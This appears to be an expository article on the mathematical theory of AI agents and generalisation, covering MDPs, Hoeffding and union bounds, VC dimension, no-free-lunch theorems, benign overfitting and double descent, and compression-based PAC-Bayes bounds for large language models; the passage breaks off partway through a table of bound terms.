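# Mathematical theory of AI agents: what theorems about learning, generalisation and planning establish about real systems

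## What a theorem about an agent says, and how to read one

The mathematical theory of AI agents uses definitions and proofs to study systems that receive observations, choose actions and improve with experience. It draws on several older fields. Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits a sample of data will also fit new data. Reinforcement learning theory studies agents that learn from rewards which actions to take, and how much experience they need to do so. Complexity theory provides results on how much computation a task requires, and control theory provides much of the vocabulary of states and feedback.

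Much of this work is older than the systems people now want to apply it to. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how classical results gave clean guarantees for simple learners, but neural networks then trained and generalised better than those results could guarantee or explain. So a theorem about agents can be correct and still have little bearing on a particular product. To judge how relevant it is, one has to know which objects the theorem is about and exactly what it guarantees.

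### Agents and environments

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. Everything it interacts with is its environment. For example, an agent might be a program that repairs software bugs. Its actions are commands, such as opening a file, editing a line or running the tests, and its observations are whatever the computer prints in reply. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose the next command from what it has seen so far. A policy may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each possible action.

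The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The reward and the probabilities of each possible new state depend only on s and a, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. For the bug-fixer, the state is the full content of the machine, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass when the program stops and 0 otherwise.

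The bug-fixer, though, sees only the output of its own commands, never the full content of the machine. Theorists model this with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the state evolves as before but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a map from the task and the whole history of observations and actions to a distribution over next actions. In principle, an agent can replace the history with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in.

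To compare policies, one adds up their rewards. The simplest way is to take the expected total over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Another is to choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy's value in a given state is the expected discounted total from that state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) notes that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), and that this number serves as an effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Regret is the shortfall against the best policy in the comparison. If the best policy repairs 80 bugs in 100 and the agent's policy repairs 65, the regret is 0.15 per bug.

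### From language model to agent

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Pre-training a language model means adjusting a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text as well as possible. This produces a base model, which then goes through post-training. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the usual stages of post-training: training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. A loop of ordinary software, called the harness, turns the model into an agent. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the harness picks out the tool calls in the model's output, runs them, appends the results to the context (the text the model can read) and calls the model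 again, until the model signals that it has finished or reaches the limit on turns. The same paper formalises this loop as a finite-horizon POMDP with a single score between 0 and 1 at the end. On long tasks the record outgrows the context. *AdMem* (2026) distinguishes two ways developers handle this: shortening the record, by truncation or summary, or keeping it in a store and retrieving parts of it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) likens such a memory to the belief state of a POMDP. The comparison shows the risk of losing information the agent needs, since a policy that reads only a summary cannot use a file name the summary omits.

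This formalism leaves open what counts as one step. In *A Few Teacher Steps* an action is a complete turn, which may contain reasoning and several tool calls. One could equally treat every token as an action. A task of 50 turns with 2,000 tokens each has a horizon of 50 if actions are turns and 100,000 if they are tokens, so the choice changes any bound that grows with the horizon.

### Learning from examples

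Many of the basic theorems leave out actions and deal only with prediction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the set-up with mangoes at a market. The learner has tried some mangoes, knows the colour and softness of each and whether it was good, and wants a rule for the mangoes it has not tried. It might consider only rules that draw a straight line across a plot of colour against softness and call every mango on one side good. The set of rules it considers is its hypothesis class. Realizability is the assumption that this set contains a correct rule, which here means that some straight line separates the good mangoes from the bad.

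The training error of a rule is the share of the tasted mangoes that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it misjudges a new mango from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe the true error directly, but we can estimate it with the test error, the share of mistakes on mangoes that played no part in choosing the rule. All of this assumes that old and new mangoes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which statisticians call i.i.d.

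### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

1. Which environments does it cover? A guarantee for every MDP with a thousand states covers a huge family, while one for linear systems with Gaussian noise covers a small one. For a positive result, a wide family is a strength. For an impossibility result it can be a weakness, because a single contrived member of the family may be enough to prove it.

2. Which learner does it cover? Some theorems concern one algorithm and others concern every possible one. The classical results on generalisation analyse any procedure that returns the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, may only ever reach part of the hypothesis class.

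3. What are the assumptions? Independence and realizability are common ones. Unlimited computation is another, and easier to miss. Levine counts it a serious drawback of the textbook rational agent, which updates its beliefs exactly and optimises over an exponentially large space of possible futures.

4. What counts as success? It may be an error rate, a total reward or a regret. Chi and colleagues call a policy ε-accurate if its value is within ε of the best possible from every starting state, which is much more than doing well from the usual ones.

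5. Does it concern the worst case or the average? The objective that Zhu sets for a generalist agent is an average over environments and tasks, so a policy can score well on it and still fail completely in a rare environment. A worst-case guarantee would cover that environment too, and for that reason it is usually looser everywhere else.

Most guarantees are bounds. Sample complexity is the number of examples or interactions needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. An upper bound on it shows that some method succeeds with that many. A lower bound shows that every method of a stated kind needs at least that many in the worst case. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and someone wants to tell which, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. An inequality given below shows that counting heads works with 60,000 flips. No method works with fewer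 than about 27,000. About 27,000 flips are also enough, so the upper bound of 60,000 is a little over twice the number needed.

Such a lower bound concerns the hardest problem in the family, and the problem at hand may be much easier. If the alternative to a fair coin is one that lands heads 90% of the time, 13 flips are enough. For the same reason, the lack of a guarantee is only weak evidence that a method will fail. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical theory gives a guarantee over all possible distributions only when the hypothesis class is simple, and that a complex class may still do well on the distributions that actually occur.

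In the phrase "with probability at least 1−δ", the probability is over the random draw of the data. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times with new samples at δ = 0.05, the guarantee would fail in at most about one repetition in twenty. It may not be possible to tell from a single repetition whether the guarantee failed in it.

Needing a lot of data is also different from needing a lot of computation. Detecting the bias of the 51% coin takes tens of thousands of flips, but the only computation is a count. Chess requires no data, since the rules specify everything, yet exhaustive search for the best move is out of reach. Chi and colleagues separate the two requirements in what they call the model-based approach, which uses samples to estimate how the environment responds to each action and computation to plan, that is, to find the best policy for the estimated environment. One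 planning method, value iteration, starts from a guess at the value of every action in every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With γ = 0.99 and initial guesses off by at most 100, about 690 sweeps bring every guess within 0.1 of the true value. That is quick for a thousand states, but an environment that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 10^30 states, too many for even one sweep.

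### A test on 10,000 fresh cases

Suppose we test a finished model on 10,000 cases that nobody used in building it, and it gets 800 wrong, a measured error of 8%. How far from 8% can the true error be?

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives an answer. It covers averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, and a record of mistakes (1 for wrong, 0 for right) is such a quantity. For n cases and any margin ε,

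P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.014. So, at 95% confidence, the true error lies between about 6.6% and 9.4%.

The inequality holds because a large deviation would require many independent cases to deviate from the average in the same direction. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) derives it briefly. Write Δ for the true error minus the measured error. By Markov's inequality, for any positive number λ, the chance that Δ is at least ε is at most the mean of exp(λΔ) divided by exp(λε). Because the cases are independent and each lies between 0 and 1, that mean is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). Choosing λ = 4nε minimises the bound, giving exp(−2nε²), and allowing for deviations in the other direction doubles it.

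The margin doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it is the same for ten parameters or a trillion. It does depend heavily on the number of cases. A measured accuracy of 90% on 50 cases is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 71%, whereas on 10,000 cases the lower bound is 88.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Raising the confidence level has less effect, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 on 10,000 cases widens the margin only from 0.0136 to 0.0195.

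Hoeffding's margin also allows for the most variable data possible. If the true error rate is 1%, mistakes are rare and the average fluctuates less. In this case, a Bernstein-type bound, which Gorriz derives in the same way, uses the variance to cut the margin for underestimating the error from 0.012 to about 0.0025.

This guarantee covers every source of cases and every model, however the model was made, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. It measures success by the average error rate, so a model with a true error of 8% could still be wrong on every input from a group that makes up 5% of the inputs.

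Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the test cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows why the inequality can't be applied in the same way to training data. For each fixed model, there is a small set of datasets on which its measured error is misleading. The inequality limits the size of that set but doesn't identify its members. Training selects the model using the data, so it may select one for which this dataset is misleading. A model that memorised its training cases would be an extreme example. A valid bound based on training data therefore has to cover every model the learner could have chosen.

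The guarantee also stops holding if the cases change. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving mathematical inequalities that passes its held-out tests but disappoints the mathematicians who use it. The test problems used the same standard forms and substitutions as the training problems. Hoeffding's inequality would still apply to that test, but its bound would cover only problems drawn the same way as the test problems, not the problems its users have.

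An agent's actions also help determine which cases it meets. Zhu notes that a policy trained on demonstrations learns from histories produced by someone else's behaviour but acts on histories produced by its own. A 1% error rate on recorded decisions therefore applies only to situations like the recorded ones. The remedy is to let the agent run and count each whole task as one case. If the tasks are independent draws and each ends in a score between 0 and 1, the same formula applies, with n as the number of tasks. Ten thousand steps within 200 tasks give n = 200 and a margin of nearly 0.1.

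### Certifying, explaining and predicting

The test on 10,000 cases gives a figure, with stated confidence, for how well this model will do on cases from the same source. It doesn't explain why the model does well. Nagarajan objects that treating the test as an explanation amounts to saying that the learner does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. That leaves open how the learner does well on held-out data it never saw. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had.

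The classical explanation meets that standard, since it appeals only to the simplicity of the hypothesis class or to a penalty on complexity during training. But it may not be true of large neural networks. Nagarajan suggests judging an explanatory bound by whether it rises and falls with the real generalisation gap as the number of parameters, the label noise or the amount of training data changes, even if the bound's values are far too large.

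Predicting means saying in advance how a system will behave, ideally before anyone trains it. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning that favours quantitative forecasts of average behaviour, which experiments can refute, over rigorous worst-case bounds. They want it to resemble laws such as Kepler's and Hooke's. A curve fitted to past training runs may forecast the next one well, but it certifies nothing without a proof that the trend must continue. Nagarajan also counts the held-out test as a predictive tool because it is precise, but it requires a finished model and labelled data.

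Disputes about whether theory "works" for modern AI often confuse these uses of a theorem. A critic may point to a vacuous bound, a true guarantee that is too weak to be useful as a certificate, such as an error rate of at most 600%. But the bound may have been meant to explain why larger training sets help, in which case the critic should check whether it shrinks as the training set grows.

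## Why classical generalisation bounds fail for large neural networks

The simplest way to get a bound that covers every model the learner could have chosen is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one and add up the probabilities that the individual bounds fail.

Suppose the hypothesis class H contains |H| hypotheses and the learner has m independent examples. For any single hypothesis, the chance that its training error is off by ε or more from its true error is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). The chance that at least one hypothesis is off by that much is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2|H| exp(−2mε²). Mathematicians call this step a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every hypothesis in the class has a generalisation gap of at most

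sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

The bound holds whichever hypothesis the learner picks, and however it picks it. Compared with the margin for a finished model, the only new term is ln|H|, which accounts for choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data.

Because the price is a logarithm, a fair amount of choice is cheap. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, imagine an engineer who tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 validation cases. They put the gap between validation and test error below 3.4 percentage points with 99% confidence, and the formula above gives about 2.4. (The engineer must draw up the list of models before looking at the validation data.)

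If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any hypothesis in the class, then |H| is at most 2^1000 and ln|H| is at most about 693. With 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap between training error and true error to at most 0.06. A hypothesis that gets 5% of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most 11%.

A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits to specify, so ln|H| is about 78 billion. If its developers train it on a billion documents and treat these as independent examples, each scored between 0 and 1, the bound comes to about 6. No error rate can exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take nearly 4 trillion documents.

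### Counting behaviours instead of hypotheses

Counting hypotheses doesn't work for the straight lines in the mango example, because there are infinitely many. But straight lines can split any given sample into good and bad in only a limited number of ways. Of the about 10^30 ways to label 100 mangoes good or bad, straight lines can produce at most 9,902.

A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them, and its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines shatter three points that form a triangle but never four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of ways a class of VC dimension d can label m points grows no faster than about m^d, so a term of about d ln m replaces ln|H| in the bound.

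Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of classifiers has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Uniform convergence means that, with enough examples, the gap between training error and true error is below any chosen ε for every classifier in the class at once, with high probability and whatever the data distribution. Even a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension, and Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves sin(αx) as an example. For standard networks, VC dimension grows with size. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a bound of order dh/√m for a network with d layers of h units trained on m examples. With 5 layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training images, that is about 21 before constant factors, although the gap between two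 error rates cannot exceed 1.

Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the actual training inputs. Flip a fair coin for each input to get a random label σ of +1 or −1, then find the hypothesis whose predictions match these labels best. Averaged over many rounds of coin flips, the quality of the best match is

E_σ [ max over h of (1/m) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

This number is 0 for a class with a single hypothesis and 1 for a class that can match any labels. In two-way classification, the true error exceeds the training error by at most this number plus a small margin like Hoeffding's, so a value near 1 makes the bound vacuous.

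### No free lunch, and why real data is different

All of these bounds get tighter as the class gets less flexible, so the learner has to rule out some possibilities before it sees any data. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, shows that no learner can avoid this, in the sense that no algorithm beats guessing when all target functions count equally. If there are finitely many possible inputs and two possible labels, and the training sample leaves some inputs out, then every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs outside the sample. The average is over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, with equal weight on each. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that leaving out the training inputs removes credit for reproducing their labels.

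Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them tasty or not. After a learner has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the other two remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one of the four labellings, wrong about both in another, and right about only one in the remaining two.

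The weak point is the equal weighting, which amounts to assuming that the next label is still a coin toss however many examples we have seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that anyone who wants to conclude that all algorithms are equivalent must justify that assumption, and that Wolpert doesn't. Without it, a weaker statement still holds, namely that every learner that takes only data as input does badly on some problem where another learner does well. So every such learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some answers over others that does not come from the data.

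Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to explain what sets real problems apart. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. Almost no string has a description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. An average over all target functions is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones. The paper uses this fact to prove its own no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier that predicted labels better than chance could be used to compress them, and random labels can't be compressed. So once the dataset is much larger than the classifier's description, no classifier can do appreciably better than guessing on random labels.

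Labels in real datasets can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the labels of standard image collections and of tables on subjects such as airline delays, and in most cases needed far fewer bits than listing the labels directly would take. They also arranged the columns of such tables as pixels and trained a network designed for photographs on the resulting images. The network still generalised well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

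### Networks that fit random labels

In the classical account, a learner's bias comes from choosing a limited class of functions, or from a penalty that keeps it to the simple functions in a larger class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this account fits neural networks. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on it with unchanged settings.

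A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all of the random labels, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about chance level. With the true labels and no explicit penalty on complexity, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in a thousand categories, another network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

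A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the inputs has the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be about that large, which makes it useless for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Regularisation does not explain the smaller gap either, because adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

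Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide and sorts them. It then gives the network one hidden unit per input, which switches on just before that input. Only the first unit is active at the first input, so its outgoing weight can be set to give the right output there. The second unit's outgoing weight can then be set to correct the output at the second input without changing the first, and so on. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images used in the experiment, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the trained network.

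Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label experiment also counts against the idea that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class. If training could reach only simple hypotheses, the training error on random labels would have been high.

### When even the smallest class is too large

Training can reach complicated models on random labels, but on real data it may stay within a small set of good models. A bound would then need to cover only that set. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that even such a bound can fail, in a setting as simple as a linear classifier.

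Each input in the example has a signal part, which determines the label, and a noise part with D random coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of training examples m. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per training example, which adds the example, multiplied by its label, to the weights. With the chosen sizes, the signal part adds 4 to the score for the correct label on every input. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 more, because the weights contain that example's own noise. On a new input, the noise part adds almost nothing, because it is nearly at right angles to the noise in the weights. The classifier therefore labels nearly all inputs correctly, both in training and on new data.

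If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example and the signals and labels are left alone, each example scores about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. The noise is symmetric, so this reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, there are many pairs in which neither the dataset nor its reversed version is excluded. For such a pair, the classifier trained on one dataset has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in the other. The bound is therefore close to 1, even for a class that contains only the low-error classifiers this algorithm produces.

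They found the same effect in a network trained to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every one wrong. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while two published bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. These bounds fail even as explanations of generalisation, if an explanatory bound must rise and fall with the actual gap between training and test error.

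The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which also require that no classifier looks much worse on the sample than it really is. It does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with an explicit penalty, and the published bounds improved when training used larger batches. It also does not contradict the 1971 theorem, because uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes.

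### Benign overfitting and double descent in a linear model

The linear classifier above fits a lot of noise without harming its predictions on new inputs. When a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well, researchers call this benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain another problem it creates for bounds on the gap between training error and true error. If 10% of labels are unpredictable errors, a model that fits every training label has zero training error but a true error of at least 10%, so the gap stays at least 10 percentage points however much data arrives.

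A small regression problem shows how fitting noise can be harmless. Let y equal x plus noise, both with variance 1. The learner has 100 examples. Besides x, it receives D junk features, which are random numbers unrelated to y with variances that add up to 5. It fits one weight per feature by least squares. If many choices of weights fit perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. No method can get an average squared error below 1 on new data. For this learner the averages are approximately:

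| Junk features | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
| 49 | 2.0 |
| 97 | 99 |
| 200 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 |

With 49 junk features there are still twice as many examples as weights, so some of the noise averages out. With 97 there are almost as many weights as examples, so the fit has to pass close to every point, which often requires enormous weights on junk features. Past 100 weights, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights overall fits the noise by putting a small weight on each junk feature. With thousands of junk features, these small contributions add up to exactly the noise in each training example, but on a new input they have random signs and nearly cancel.

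The fall in error after the number of parameters passes the number of examples is the second half of double descent. The table omits the first half because the model with no junk is already correct. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show the full curve by fitting Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves, to noisy samples of a smooth function. The error first falls as added terms capture the shape, then rises to a peak when there are as many terms as samples, then falls again. Across three target functions tested together, the smaller models needed a carefully chosen number of terms, but beyond the peak any sufficiently large number worked well.

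Whether overfitting is benign depends on whether the method favours the features that matter, not on size alone. If x had the same variance as each of the 10,000 junk features, the smallest perfect fit would give x a weight of about 0.01 instead of 1, and its predictions would be no better than always answering zero. Lavie and colleagues call such overfitting catastrophic, and call it tempered when fitting the noise does moderate damage.

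Deep networks also show double descent during training, but the mechanism there is less clear. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest fitted the correctly labelled images during the first 100 passes through the data. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000, then fell again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well, but their test loss did not fall a second time. It levelled off in the middle-sized network and rose in the smallest. So a perfect fit is not enough for benign overfitting. Kubo and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism for noisy data.

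### How much of this is new?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that these phenomena are neither new nor peculiar to neural networks, and that understanding them never required rethinking generalisation. Double descent appeared in work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, three decades before it became famous. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, can also fit every label in a partly random set and still predict reasonably well, as Zhang and colleagues found for neural networks.

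Wilson's unifying idea is soft inductive bias, in which the learner keeps a very large class of hypotheses and prefers some over others that fit equally well, instead of excluding any from the class. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's degree. It returns a straight line when the data lie on one, and it uses the higher terms to fit pure noise exactly. A polynomial restricted to low degrees could also return the line, but it could not fit the noise exactly.

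A matching theorem modifies only the union bound. Each hypothesis h gets a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, and the share δP(h) of the failure probability. The weights add up to 1. In the bound, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, so a hypothesis with a large weight gets a tight guarantee however many others the class contains. If hypotheses with shorter descriptions get larger weights, one can compute the bound from a trained model's compressed size, and for some large networks the result is not vacuous. Wilson offers this as the precise sense in which enormous models can be simple, which Zhang and colleagues had said was missing.

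There is some evidence that language models favour simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from i × (i + 2). The probability fell exponentially with the length of the formula, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights favoured repetitive sequences, so part of the preference comes from the architecture.

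Wilson concedes that other things do set neural networks apart:

- They learn their own features. A network can learn to treat two faces turned at the same angle as similar, even when the images differ in almost every pixel.
- They are unusually general. A language model trained only to continue text can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series.
- Separately trained networks tend to be connected by paths of parameter settings along which the training loss stays near zero.

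Even these, on Wilson's account, are matters of degree, and why larger networks compress better remains an open question.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the preference for simple models does not yet explain why large networks generalise. The classical theorem guarantees a small gap between training and test error for a simple class of models, assuming only that the examples are independent. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. The length of a model's description depends on the language chosen to describe it. The weighted bound holds for any weights assigned to the models, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data have large weights, which is an assumption about the data. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity preference of standard networks suits images but not tabular data.

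Zhang and colleagues also warn against equating small weights with simplicity. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the error of the smallest-weights fit from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. Nagarajan and Kolter add that PAC-Bayes bounds, a family related to the weighted bound, are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

Wilson is right about the history, and that a theorem of the old kind applies to a network once someone has shown that the network compresses. But this only certifies a model that has already been trained. Explaining why the model generalises also requires explaining why training produced something compressible. Training on random labels cannot do so, because random labels have no short description. Photographs and text do have short descriptions, but the weighted bound does not explain why gradient descent finds them.

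## Generalisation bounds that give real numbers for language models

Getting a number from the weighted bound requires choosing the weights before seeing the data and then training a model that has a large weight. Data compression is one way to do both.

Fix a code in advance, meaning a rule for writing any model as a string of bits from which a computer can rebuild it, such that no string is the beginning of another. Give a model that takes L(h) bits the weight 2^(−L(h)). These weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes L(h) ln 2. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and Δ and there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1−δ every model satisfies

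true loss ≤ training loss + Δ sqrt((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The number of parameters no longer appears in the bound. Counting hypotheses gave a margin of about 6 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a billion documents. If someone could compress that model to one megabyte, the margin would be about 0.05.

Ideally L(h) would be the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which gives the weights known as Solomonoff's prior. Nobody can compute this complexity in general, but any working compressor gives an upper limit on it, which is enough for the bound. The code must not depend on the training data, because otherwise one could define a code in which the trained model is the single bit 1.

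A model that makes no training mistakes needs far fewer examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents this classical case, in which the number of examples depends on the model's description length, L(h). A model with true error above ε gets n examples right with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which is less than exp(−εn). Summing this bound over all models with their weights shows that (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For a 1,000-bit model, an error of 1% and δ = 0.05, that is about 70,000 examples, whereas the square-root formula would require about 3.5 million.

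### The PAC-Bayes form

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution Q over models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version:

average true loss ≤ average training loss + Δ sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over these draws, and measures how far Q has moved from the prior weights P. If Q puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is the compression bound again, apart from a small logarithmic term. If Q is spread evenly over 1,024 models with equal prior weights, the divergence falls by ln 1,024, or 10 bits. The penalty is therefore smaller when many similar models would do equally well.

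Like the union bound, the inequality holds whatever the training procedure, because it holds for every Q at once. Only P has to be fixed before the data arrive.

Generalisation bounds can also take forms other than the square root. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which concerns language models that grade answers, gets its tightest certificates from a variant of a bound by Olivier Catoni.

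### From documents to tokens

A language model's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the next token a probability near zero. To limit it, researchers smooth the model by mixing its predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

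The first non-vacuous bounds for language models treated whole documents as independent examples. There were so few documents that these bounds required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which left GPT-2 variants that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024).

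Tokens in a document are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. But given the text so far, the difference between the loss on the actual next token and the average loss over all the next tokens the source might have produced has mean zero. By Azuma's inequality, sums of such differences, called martingales, stay near zero almost as reliably as sums of independent quantities, so n can be the number of tokens.

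With 1.2 trillion tokens, mild compression was enough. Lotfi and colleagues took public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits each and obtained these guarantees:

| Model | Loss guaranteed to be at most (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 |

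The largest model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee, because a description ten times as long makes the square-root term in the bound about three times as large.

To check that such bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed them for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best chain, which used one previous token, had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for a small GPT-2 model on the same text.

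The guarantee bounds the model's prediction error if someone redrew the next token in each context from the text used to compute the guarantee. This tests more than memorisation, because most contexts allow many continuations and a model that had memorised only one would often be wrong. But the guarantee does not cover new contexts, so it is weaker than one for new documents.

### Adding up the terms

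Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the token bound into separately measurable parts. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that published scaling laws recommend for a fixed computing budget. They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that uses the variation of the loss, much as a Bernstein-type bound improves on Hoeffding's. Less variation means that fewer examples are enough, as with the model that makes no mistakes, and the largest term becomes proportional to the description length instead of its square root.

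Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the number of bits kept per parameter and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The complexity C is the length of the model's description, in nats, per training token. Apart from a negligible term, it is

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2.

With N/D = 1/20 and b = 3, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000, ln V is about 11 nats, the loss from random guessing. The gap between the original model's training loss and the expected loss of its smoothed and rounded version is then at most the sum of four terms:

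| Term | What it accounts for | Size in nats |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | length of the model's description | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
| Σ√C | variation of the loss between tokens, with Σ ≈ 1/10 | 1/30 ≈ 0.03 |
| √(2C) | smoothing | 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 |
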